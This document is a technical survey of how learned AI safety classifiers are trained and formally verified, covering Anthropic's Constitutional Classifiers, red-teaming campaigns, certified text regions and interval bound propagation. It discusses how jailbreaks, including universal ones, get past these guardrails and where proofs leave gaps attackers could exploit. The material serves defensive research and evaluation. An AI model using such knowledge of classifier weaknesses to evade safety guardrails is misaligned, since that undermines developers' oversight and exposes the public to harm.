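# Training learned safety classifiers with gradients from formal verifiers and differentiable relaxations

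## Safety classifiers, verifiers and the missing gradient

A safety classifier is a learned model that scores text, actions or an AI system's internal activations as harmful or harmless. Developers use such classifiers in guardrails, which filter the requests a language model receives and the answers it returns. A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a neural network for every input in some set. Researchers would like to combine the two, so that a developer could write down a property such as "everything in this region scores as harmful" and train the classifier until a verifier can prove it. However, neural networks learn from gradients, which show how to adjust their weights, and a verifier's yes-or-no answer does not provide one. Several lines of work on bounds, logic and optimisation try to supply a usable gradient. Most of the evidence for them comes from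 image classifiers and controllers; applications to language-model safety are few, small and recent.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses safety classifiers to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds them. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every listed category. The team expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards),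 and then fine-tunes language models on the labelled result.

One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the answer as the model produces it, and after each token (a word or a piece of one) estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the guardrail cuts the answer off. The team searched for the pair of thresholds that catches the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits.

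The loss that trains the answer classifier has a useful gradient, which a verifier's verdict lacks. At every token position, the loss adds a cross-entropy term, which equals −log *p* if the answer is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, where *p* is the estimated probability of harm. A small change in the network's weights makes a small change in *p* and so in the loss, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. In deployment, though, a single token scoring above the threshold stops the answer, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues found that training on this running maximum improves performance but can become unstable, since gradients flow only through the top-scoring token. They therefore start with the per-token loss and shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training. The objective that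 better matches deployment gives a less useful gradient, and this trade-off is much more severe with verifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system after attackers had learned to elicit answers that look innocent without the prompt. The new classifiers read prompt and answer together. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations, screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a second classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe's training loss also handles the problem of the maximum more smoothly, by weighting each token in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the token's score averaged over a short window. Raising τ from near zero to a very large value shifts the weight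 from the highest score alone to all tokens equally. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to computation.

### What red-teaming can establish

The evidence for these guardrails comes largely from red-teaming, in which people try to break the system on the developer's behalf. In the first campaign, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a single jailbreak that would make the system answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed all ten questions answered, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the participants were testing a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to deploy. The practical version, which raised refusals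 by only 0.38 percentage points, was tested in the paper with automated attacks but not with a comparable human campaign. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

A public demo followed in February 2025, described in Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every harmful question in a domain. Anthropic did not alter the classifiers during the demo, so they had the same weakness from the start, and a five-day demo would have missed it.

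The successor did better, with one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak found in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, even though the programme had found no jailbreak of that version that answered every question in full detail. CAISI in the US and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found vulnerabilities in Constitutional Classifiers both before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although for some models the search now takes experts longer. The result also depends on who is searching. Anthropic's automated red-teaming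 system Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosafety comparisons, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

More hours of testing do not close the gap. If a tester draws *n* prompts independently from some source and the classifier handles all of them correctly, the failure rate on that source is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.003% for 100,000 prompts. That bound does not apply to an attacker, who searches for prompts that fail and may need only one. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) argues for proofs on the same grounds, because tests on a finite set of inputs cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest, which may include inputs that are common in real use.

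### The verification problem

Write *f*θ(*x*) for the harm score that a classifier with weights θ gives to an input *x*. Let *R* be a region of inputs that the classifier ought to flag, for instance all activation vectors within a small distance of the one that a known harmful prompt produces. With *t* as the threshold, the verification problem is to prove that

for every *x* in *R*, *f*θ(*x*) > *t*.

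The specification is the property to be proved. Singh and colleagues split it into a precondition on the inputs (here, *x* lies in *R*) and a postcondition on the output (here, the score exceeds *t*). *R* usually contains infinitely many points, so a verifier cannot check them one by one and has to reason about the whole set.

Most tools check a property by searching for a counterexample. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verification algorithms either find an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition, or determine that none exists. The solver query is therefore the negation of the property: is there an *x* in *R* with *f*θ(*x*) ≤ *t*? SAT ("satisfiable") means that such a point exists and the specification is false, while UNSAT means that there is no such point and the specification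 holds. Newcomers often misread SAT as meaning that the property holds. The standard query language, VNN-LIB, accepts only negated queries, and users have to negate the property by hand, so they can make a mistake that no solver would detect.

A SAT verdict is easier to check than an UNSAT verdict. For SAT, anyone can run the classifier once on the counterexample and look at the score. UNSAT is a claim about infinitely many points, so it needs a certificate, which is a checkable proof of the specification. A typical certificate is a lower bound on the score over all of *R*, together with the steps used to derive it. If the steps are valid and the bound exceeds *t*, the specification holds.

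A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always proves a true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Achieving both with a reasonable amount of computation is hard. For feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, Singh and colleagues cite the result that checking robustness is NP-complete. The worst-case running time of every known algorithm for such problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. State-of-the-art verifiers are therefore sound but in general incomplete, so they fail to prove some true properties. They can handle networks with millions of neurons, but the language models that developers fine-tune into safety classifiers commonly have billions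 of parameters.

### Why a verdict cannot train a network

Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the loss were the verdict itself, 0 for "proved" and 1 for "counterexample exists". A classifier with a single weight, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, shows the problem. If the region is all *x* between 1 and 2 and the threshold is 1, the specification holds exactly when *w* > 1.

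| Weight *w* | Lowest score in the region | Verdict | Slope of the verdict | Worst-case margin | Slope of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | SAT | 0 | −7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | SAT | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | UNSAT | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

At *w* = −3 the classifier fails everywhere in the region, and at *w* = 0.9 it fails only near one edge. The verdict is the same in both cases and its slope is zero, so training would leave *w* unchanged. The verdict changes only at *w* = 1, where it jumps and so has no slope.

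The argument carries over to real networks. Define the worst-case margin as

*m*(θ) = (lowest value of *f*θ(*x*) over *R*) − *t*.

For a continuous network and a closed, bounded region, *m* varies continuously with the weights. If *m*(θ) is negative, it stays negative under a small enough change in the weights, so the verdict stays SAT and its gradient is zero. The same reasoning applies if *m*(θ) is positive. The verdict can change only where *m*(θ) is zero, and it has no gradient where it jumps. Averaging over many regions does not help, because the share of 1,000 regions that a verifier can prove is still piecewise constant in the weights. Ordinary accuracy has the same defect, which is why classifiers, including Anthropic's, train on cross-entropy rather than on the percentage of correct answers.

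The last two columns of the table suggest training the classifier to increase the worst-case margin, which, unlike the verdict, has a useful slope at all three weights. A line of algebra gives the margin in the one-weight example. For a deep network, computing it exactly is at least as hard as verification, because *m*(θ) determines whether the specification holds. Training therefore has to use an approximation, and it matters a great deal whether that approximation overestimates or underestimates the margin.

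### Cautious and optimistic approximations

The specification holds if the classifier's score stays above the threshold throughout the region. The cautious approximation uses a linear function that is never greater than the score. If this lower bound stays above the threshold throughout the region, so does the score, which proves the specification. If the bound falls below the threshold anywhere, the result is inconclusive, and a bound that is too loose will reject a classifier that meets the specification. The optimistic approximation measures the score at a few hundred points. Even if the score is above the threshold at all of them, it may fall below in between, in which case the test accepts a classifier that violates the specification.

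The cautious method gives a lower bound *L* ≤ *m*(θ), and the optimistic method gives an upper bound *U* ≥ *m*(θ). If *L* is above zero, the specification is proved. If *U* is zero or less, the measured spot is a counterexample that disproves the specification. If *L* is at or below zero and *U* is above it, the specification is neither proved nor disproved. A relaxation, which replaces the exact problem with an easier one, keeps a verifier sound only if the resulting bound never exceeds *m*(θ).

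Both kinds of error also affect training. Singh and colleagues warn that an imprecise verifier in the training loop can over-regularise the network, which then learns to satisfy a crude bound and loses accuracy on ordinary inputs. A more precise verifier does not reliably fix this, because its calculations can make the optimisation too complicated to solve well. It also needs more computation, and the training loop runs it at every iteration. With the optimistic approach, training on violating examples, most networks still cannot be proved safe.

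### Four routes to a training signal

Researchers have found four main ways to obtain a usable gradient. Certified training differentiates a verifier's bounds, which in the simplest case are a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, and moves the worst-case bound to the correct side of the threshold. Differentiable logic turns a written rule into a real-valued loss that grows with the size of the violation. A third approach differentiates the output of an optimisation or satisfiability solver with respect to its inputs, using the gradient of a substitute function wherever the true gradient is zero or undefined. Counterexample-guided training uses an ordinary loss to raise the classifier's score on failing points found by a verifier or an attack, so it does not need to differentiate the verdict.

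Singh and colleagues claim only that certified training produces networks that are "more likely to satisfy specifications" and easier to verify. Any guarantee has to come from a sound check of the finished network, not from the gradients used to train it. A training signal can therefore be crude, or even optimistic, without producing a false proof. A bad signal wastes computing time or accuracy, and the final check then fails. The check has to cover the intended property and the network as it runs in practice. Cordeiro and colleagues point to published cases in which training optimised a different property from the one being verified, and to proofs about real-number arithmetic for networks that run on floating-point numbers. A certificate also holds only for the weights that were verified, so a developer who fine-tunes the classifier again, for example to block a new jailbreak, has to run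 the verifier again.

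## Choosing the region of text or activations to certify

A certificate covers only the region *R* named in the specification, so the choice of region determines how useful the proof is. For image classifiers, the standard region contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount ε. Every point in this region is itself an image, and if ε is small enough, people see the same picture in all of them.

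Text has no natural region to certify. Words are discrete, so there is no halfway point between two of them that a user could type. Even a one-word edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when deleting "not" from "Which cleaning products should I not mix?" turns a safety question into a worrying one. An attacker can also replace every word of a harmful request without changing its meaning. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the usual measure of a network's sensitivity, the change in output per unit of change in a numerical input, does not apply directly to text.

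Researchers have tried certifying either a set of texts or a set of activation vectors, which the network computes from text. The set of texts is usually every text an attacker could produce using a list of permitted edits. A proof over this set is easy to interpret but leaves out most ways of rephrasing a request. A region of vectors can be much larger, but it is hard to tell which texts produce vectors inside it.

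### Word swaps, typos and added text

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues worked with classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For each word in a review, they listed up to eight similar words, taken from a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart. At test time, they used a language model to remove swaps that would make the text much less likely. The region to certify is every review an attacker can produce with any combination of the remaining swaps. A typical review in the IMDB dataset has about 10³¹ variants, far too many to check one by one.

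The method draws a box around the vectors of all the permitted words. If three words have first coordinates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.9 along the first axis, and its range along every other axis is set the same way. The box also contains points that belong to no word. This makes the method conservative, since a property that holds throughout the box also holds for the words in it. Jia and colleagues then pass the box through the network's hidden layers as intervals and train on the resulting bound.

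The best model classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, and its certified accuracy was 74.2% on a 1,000-review test sample. An attack that searched for damaging combinations of swaps left it 75.0% accurate, so the certified bound was close to the true worst-case accuracy. The same network with ordinary training was 89% accurate on unaltered reviews but had only 0.1% certified accuracy.

This guarantee applies to real text: for 74.2% of the reviews, no permitted combination of swaps changes the classifier's correct answer. But it covers only swaps on the list. Almost half of the 50,000-word vocabulary has no listed neighbours, so replacing any of those words falls outside the region. Chaining neighbours together to cover more words does not work. Jia and colleagues found that it would put 19,122 words in a single group, including both "excellent" and "terrible". The region also excludes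 word insertions, word deletions, and paraphrases that change sentence structure.

Later work on word swaps raised certified accuracy somewhat. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 76.45% on IMDB. It gives no result for the interval method on BERT, an early transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become useless. This matters for safety classifiers, which developers usually build from transformers much deeper than the network in the film-review experiment.

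Edit distance gives a region that includes insertions and deletions. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) trains a convolutional classifier so that one edit can change its scores by only a limited amount. The gap between the top two class scores then gives a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the method verified 38.80% of predictions against one edit and 13.93% against two. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies a similar region for a smoothed classifier, which averages its answers over randomly altered copies of the text. Both proofs cover typos, but someone rewording a harmful request would normally change far more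 than two characters.

The region in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) is closer to a real jailbreak. It contains a harmful prompt followed by any string of up to *d* tokens, which covers the nonsense suffixes that some automated attacks add. The method runs a harmfulness filter on the input and on every version made by deleting up to *d* tokens from the end, then flags the input if the filter flags any of them. When the input is a harmful prompt with a suffix, one of these versions is the original prompt, so the method catches such inputs at least as often as the filter catches the originals. The proof doesn't require analyzing the network, but it doesn't cover reworded prompts, and each extra version is another chance to flag a harmless request by mistake.

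### Boxes around sentence embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a network computes from a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If that worked perfectly, a small box around the embedding of one harmful request would contain the embeddings of its paraphrases, and the verifier could use the same tools as for images. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how far embeddings fall short of this. They use "embedding gap" to mean the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent.

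The experiments tested small classifiers on two datasets. One has a positive class of 3,400 questions asking whether the speaker is a robot, and the other has a positive class of 989 medical queries. Thousands of variants of these sentences were generated by adding typos, by dropping, repeating or reordering words, and, for the medical queries, by having a language model rewrite whole sentences. For each type of region, the experiments measured how many boxes ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, could prove and how many variants fell inside a box.

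| Region | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: boxes proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Box of ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| Box around each sentence and some of its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

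The smallest boxes had the highest verification rates. Of the smallest medical boxes, 97.86% were verified, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. A developer could therefore report a high verification rate and have proved almost nothing about sentences that users might type.

The boxes in the last row are fitted to the data. Casadio and colleagues embed a sentence with several of its variants, rotate the axes to align with the directions in which the points spread most, and draw the tightest box around the points. For the robot questions, these boxes have about the same average volume as the ±0.05 boxes but contain more variants, so shape matters as well as size. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 11.69% of these boxes for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical ones. Training on the worst points an attack could find inside such boxes raised those figures to 45.12% and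 82.24%.

The 47.67% in the table, however, counts variants inside any box, including the great majority of boxes, which ERAN could not verify. The test variants also come from the same original sentences as the boxes, and partly from the same kinds of edit, so independently written sentences would probably fall inside the boxes less often.

A box can also contain sentences that belong to a different class. A language model asked to rephrase the dataset question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which is no longer about being a robot. If the new question's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and recommend measuring it alongside the verification rate.

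Putting a box around each token's embedding, instead of one around the whole sentence, still leaves the problem of relating the box's size to actual text edits. Thapliyal (2026) certifies a detector with per-token boxes in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* and notes that this step takes a separate calibration.

### An exact proof for the last layer

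Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply the idea directly to safety classifiers, and they place the region deeper in the network. Each of their classifiers is a transformer followed by a small "head". The transformer turns the prompt into a vector *x* of activations, taken at the one token that gathers information from the whole prompt. The head turns this vector into a harm score

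*f*(*x*) = σ(*z*), with *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

where *w* and *b* are the head's weights and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The region is a box of activations, with limits *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ on each coordinate.

Finding the lowest score in the box takes three steps. The sigmoid always rises with *z*, so the lowest score occurs where *z* is lowest. Each coordinate contributes its own term to *z* and can move freely within its limits, so one can minimise the terms separately. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the lower limit, and a term with a negative weight at the upper limit. This gives

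*z*_min = Σᵢ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*.

If σ(*z*_min) is above the threshold, every point in the box scores as harmful. If not, the corner that attains *z*_min is a counterexample. Here the lower bound *L* equals the true worst-case margin, so the result is never inconclusive. The computation grows only linearly with the number of coordinates.

Kezins and colleagues build the box from the activations of known harmful prompts. Like Casadio and colleagues, they use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the points vary most, and rotate the axes to match. Rotating the head's weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the tighter box loses no precision. They also try several smaller boxes, one for each cluster found by HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points by density without needing the number of groups in advance.

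The third construction replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful activations. If *x* follows a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then *z* follows a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean *w*ᵀμ + *b* and variance *w*ᵀΣ*w*. This gives the probability, called coverage below, that a harmful activation scores above the threshold. Coverage describes the fitted distribution and, unlike a proof over a box, allows for some failures.

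The team fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as safety classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a general safety dataset. It built the regions from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of toxic statements. For each classifier, it chose two thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. The pessimistic threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful records.

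The verifier returned SAT, meaning that a counterexample exists, for every box configuration across all three models, single and multiple boxes, and both thresholds. Under the Gaussian mixtures, coverage at the optimal threshold was 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

### Why every box failed

Ordinary testing was enough to predict the SAT results, which Kezins and colleagues interpret as safety holes that testing alone would not establish. They report that the lowest score each classifier gave to any of the 10,000 harmful records was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. These scores are below both the optimal thresholds (0.48, 0.37 and 0.80) and the pessimistic ones (0.13, 0.15 and 0.80). A single box drawn around all the records contains those low-scoring points, so its minimum score had to be below the threshold, which guaranteed SAT without computing *z*_min.

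The same holds for a clustered configuration whenever one of its boxes contains a missed prompt. A box very likely will contain one, but this isn't guaranteed because HDBSCAN can discard outliers as noise. BERT missed 14 of the 100 harmful test records at its optimal threshold. At that rate it would miss about 1,400 of the 10,000 records, and HDBSCAN would have to discard all of them to keep missed prompts out of the boxes.

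The paper cites the low-scoring prompts as evidence that the counterexamples are not just artefacts of an oversized box. The classifiers do miss these prompts, which gives the claim some support, but they can be found without a verifier by running the classifier on 10,000 records and sorting the scores. A better test of verification would build the box only from prompts that the classifier already catches, then check whether it still contains a failing point.

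Such a test would probably also return SAT, but for a less interesting reason. The worst corner of the box combines the worst value of every coordinate. Suppose that 768 coordinates vary independently, follow normal distributions and contribute equally to the score. The worst corner of a box around the activations from 10,000 prompts would then score roughly 100 standard deviations below the average, far lower than any prompt would. Real activations are less uniform than this, but a box in hundreds of dimensions still consists mostly of corners that contain no activations from real prompts.

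It is also hard to tell whether a given corner corresponds to any text. Kezins and colleagues call it fundamentally impossible to turn a failing point back into a prompt, but that is too strong as a general claim. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely produce different final-token activations in standard decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama. In principle, then, an activation that came from a prompt identifies that prompt. Their practical recovery algorithm needs the activations at every token position, as does the method in the GPT-2 study *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). A more basic obstacle is that most failing points have no prompt to recover, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length.

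An UNSAT result would have been more informative, but its value would have depended on how many new harmful prompts fall inside the box. To measure this, the team built boxes from 9,900 harmful records and tested them on 100 others. The single box for Llama contained 23% of the held-out prompts, and using multiple boxes raised this to at most 28%. A successful proof would therefore have covered only about a quarter of new toxic prompts from the same dataset, even if no attacker tried to avoid the region.

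The authors attribute the 23% mainly to Llama spreading its representations of harm over a wide area. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the number of dimensions explains much of it. Along any one axis, a new prompt from the same source has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the other 9,900. If Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 axes were independent, a new prompt would stay within all the ranges about 44% of the time. With 768 axes, as in the smallest GPT-2, the figure would be about 86%, and the authors measured 83% for GPT-2. Fitting the rotation to the same 9,900 points probably lowers Llama's figure further, because it picks out directions in which those points happen to vary little.

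GPT-2's box has the opposite problem. Kezins and colleagues report 56% precision for it, but they define precision as the share of harmless activations that the region leaves out. Under the usual definition, it would be about 65%. The reported figure means that 44 of the 100 harmless test prompts lie inside the "harmful" box. A GPT-2 head that met this specification would have to flag all 44, so the specification itself is wrong.

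### What the mixture percentages measure

The coverage figures look like estimates of how many harmful prompts each classifier catches. One can compare them with the results on the 100 harmful and 100 harmless test records. The counts below follow from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Mixture coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
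| BERT | 0.48 (optimal) | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (optimal) | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

For BERT at its optimal threshold, the mixture gives 55% and the test gives 86%, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error in 100 records. For Llama, the threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful test records, so all of them pass by construction. A new record from the same source should fall below that threshold only about 1% of the time, but the mixture gives 20%. Either the test records differ from the 10,000 used to fit the mixture, or the Gaussians describe the scores badly.

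The BERT result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Its mixture has one component with a full covariance matrix. Fitting such a Gaussian in the standard way gives *z* the same mean and variance as the 10,000 raw scores, so the 55% is the share of a normal curve with that mean and variance that lies above the threshold. If most prompts score fairly high and a long tail scores low, the true share can be much higher. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts pass would measure it directly. For Llama, the team had to assume that the coordinates are uncorrelated, because a full covariance matrix needs far more data than 10,000 records. That assumption can make the spread of *z* too large or too small.

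At the pessimistic threshold, BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100%, but the classifier then flags 59 of 100 harmless records, and GPT-2 flags 83.

These results, for both boxes and mixtures, apply only to the head and not to the transformer beneath it, a limitation Kezins and colleagues acknowledge. The head receives only the activation vector, but an attacker controls the prompt. A jailbreak works by finding wording that makes the transformer produce an unusual vector, quite possibly outside any region built from ordinary toxic statements. A proof about the head rules out failures inside the region but doesn't prevent a prompt from producing a vector outside it.

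### Training the head on its worst corner

Kezins and colleagues use *z*_min only to check classifiers they have already trained. The same formula could be used to train the head, because *z*_min changes smoothly with the weights almost everywhere. The following example is made up for illustration.

For example, a head might have weights *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.1, with a box that runs from 0.5 to 1 on the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.8 on the second. The worst values are 0.5 for the first coordinate, because its weight is positive, and 0.8 for the second, because its weight is negative. They contribute 1 and −0.8, so adding *b* gives *z*_min = 0.3, or a score of about 0.57. If the threshold is 0.6, the specification fails.

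As long as neither weight changes sign, the worst corner stays at (0.5, 0.8), and *z*_min = 0.5*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂ + *b*. The gradient of *z*_min with respect to *w* is therefore the worst corner, and its derivative with respect to *b* is 1. A gradient ascent step with step size 0.1 gives *w* = (2.05, −0.92) and *b* = 0.2. The new *z*_min is 0.489 and the lowest score is about 0.62, so the whole box now passes.

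In practice one would minimise −log σ(*z*_min), which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a harmful example, evaluated at the worst corner. Another way of writing *z*_min shows what this does to the head. If *c*ᵢ is the centre of the box along axis *i* and *r*ᵢ is half its width, then

*z*_min = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + *b* − Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|*r*ᵢ.

In the example this is 1.2 − 0.9, where 1.2 is the score at the centre of the box and 0.9 is a penalty on large weights along axes where the harmful prompts vary a lot. Training would therefore push the head to rely on features that known harmful prompts share.

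A loss that only raises *z*_min can be satisfied by increasing *b* until the classifier flags everything. The loss therefore also needs harmless examples, either as individual points or as boxes whose highest score must stay below the threshold. With the transformer frozen, the problem is convex, like ordinary logistic regression, so gradient descent will not get stuck in a poor local minimum. But if a harmless prompt lies inside the harmful box, no head can flag the whole box without also flagging that prompt. For GPT-2, this was true of at least 44% of test prompts, so better regions would be needed before training the head.

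Training the transformer together with the head might produce such regions, but it makes the certificate harder to interpret. The activations move with each update, so the developer has to rebuild the box every time. The network could also raise *z*_min by moving the activations of all the construction prompts very close together, which would shrink the box without helping on new prompts. If the region lies further back, for instance around the token embeddings, transformer layers separate the box from the score. The worst input is then no longer a corner that the developer can find from the signs of the weights, and training needs bounds for every layer in between.

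## Output bounds as a training loss

For a linear head, the lowest score in a box equals the score at the box's centre minus Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|*r*ᵢ. Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats that calculation for every neuron in a deep network, layer by layer, up to the output. The final bound is usually loose, but it never exceeds the true minimum, and it has a gradient with respect to the weights. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used IBP to train image classifiers that had higher certified accuracy than those trained with more elaborate methods in most of their tests. The best certified training methods still compute their bounds with IBP, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

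### A box passing through two layers

Suppose a layer computes *Wx* + *c*, and its input lies in a box with centre μ and radius *r*, where *r* lists half the box's width along each axis. The output then lies in a box with

centre = *W*μ + *c* and radius = |*W*|*r*,

where |*W*| is *W* with the minus signs removed. A negative weight reverses a range without narrowing it, so the widths always add up. The limits are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to each limit separately. The resulting box is the input to the next layer.

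A made-up classifier with two inputs and two hidden units shows the steps:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *f* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5.

The classifier flags an input when the raw score *f* is above 0, so the score is also the margin. It should flag the region where *x*₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and *x*₂ is between 0 and 1.

The centre of this box is (1, 0.5) and its radius is 0.5 along both axes. The ReLU inputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ therefore have centres 1.5 and 0.5, and each has radius 1, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ between −0.5 and 1.5. After the ReLUs, *h*₁ lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1.5. The lower bound on the score uses the smallest *h*₁ and the largest *h*₂, which gives 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, so IBP can't prove the property.

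Yet the property is true. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive everywhere in the box, so *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Where *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the score simplifies to 2*x*₂ + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. In the rest of the box, the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.5, which is above 1.5, so the true minimum is 0.5.

IBP is off by 1 because it combines two values that never occur together. *h*₁ is 0.5 only when *x*₁ is 0.5, and *h*₂ is 1.5 only when *x*₁ is 1.5. IBP reduces the hidden units to two separate intervals, which don't record that both units depend on the same *x*₁. Tsay (2026) notes in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that ignoring such dependencies makes the over-approximation larger with each layer.

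Gowal and colleagues remove one source of slack at the output. Many classifiers produce one raw score per class, and the decision depends on the difference between them. If the harmful score were 2*h*₁ + 0.5 and the harmless score *h*₁ + *h*₂, the difference would again be *f*. Bounding the two scores separately gives at least 1.5 for the first and at most 4 for the second, so the lower bound on the difference is −2.5. Subtracting the weights before bounding restores the lower bound of −0.5.

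### The verified loss

For a harmful example with raw score *s*, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−*s*)), which falls as *s* rises. If *L* is a lower bound on the score over the region, then every *x* in the region satisfies

log(1 + exp(−*f*(*x*))) ≤ log(1 + exp(−*L*)).

The inequality holds at every point in the region, including the worst one, so its right-hand side, the verified loss, is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example, the loss is 0.201 at the centre of the box and 0.474 at the true worst point, while the verified loss is 0.974. An attack that searches the box for bad points can find a loss of at most 0.474. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certified training as minimising an upper bound on it.

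With more than two classes, Gowal and colleagues build worst-case scores from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class, then compute the usual cross-entropy loss on them. The equivalent for a harmless example in a safety classifier is to compute the loss on the upper bound of the harm score.

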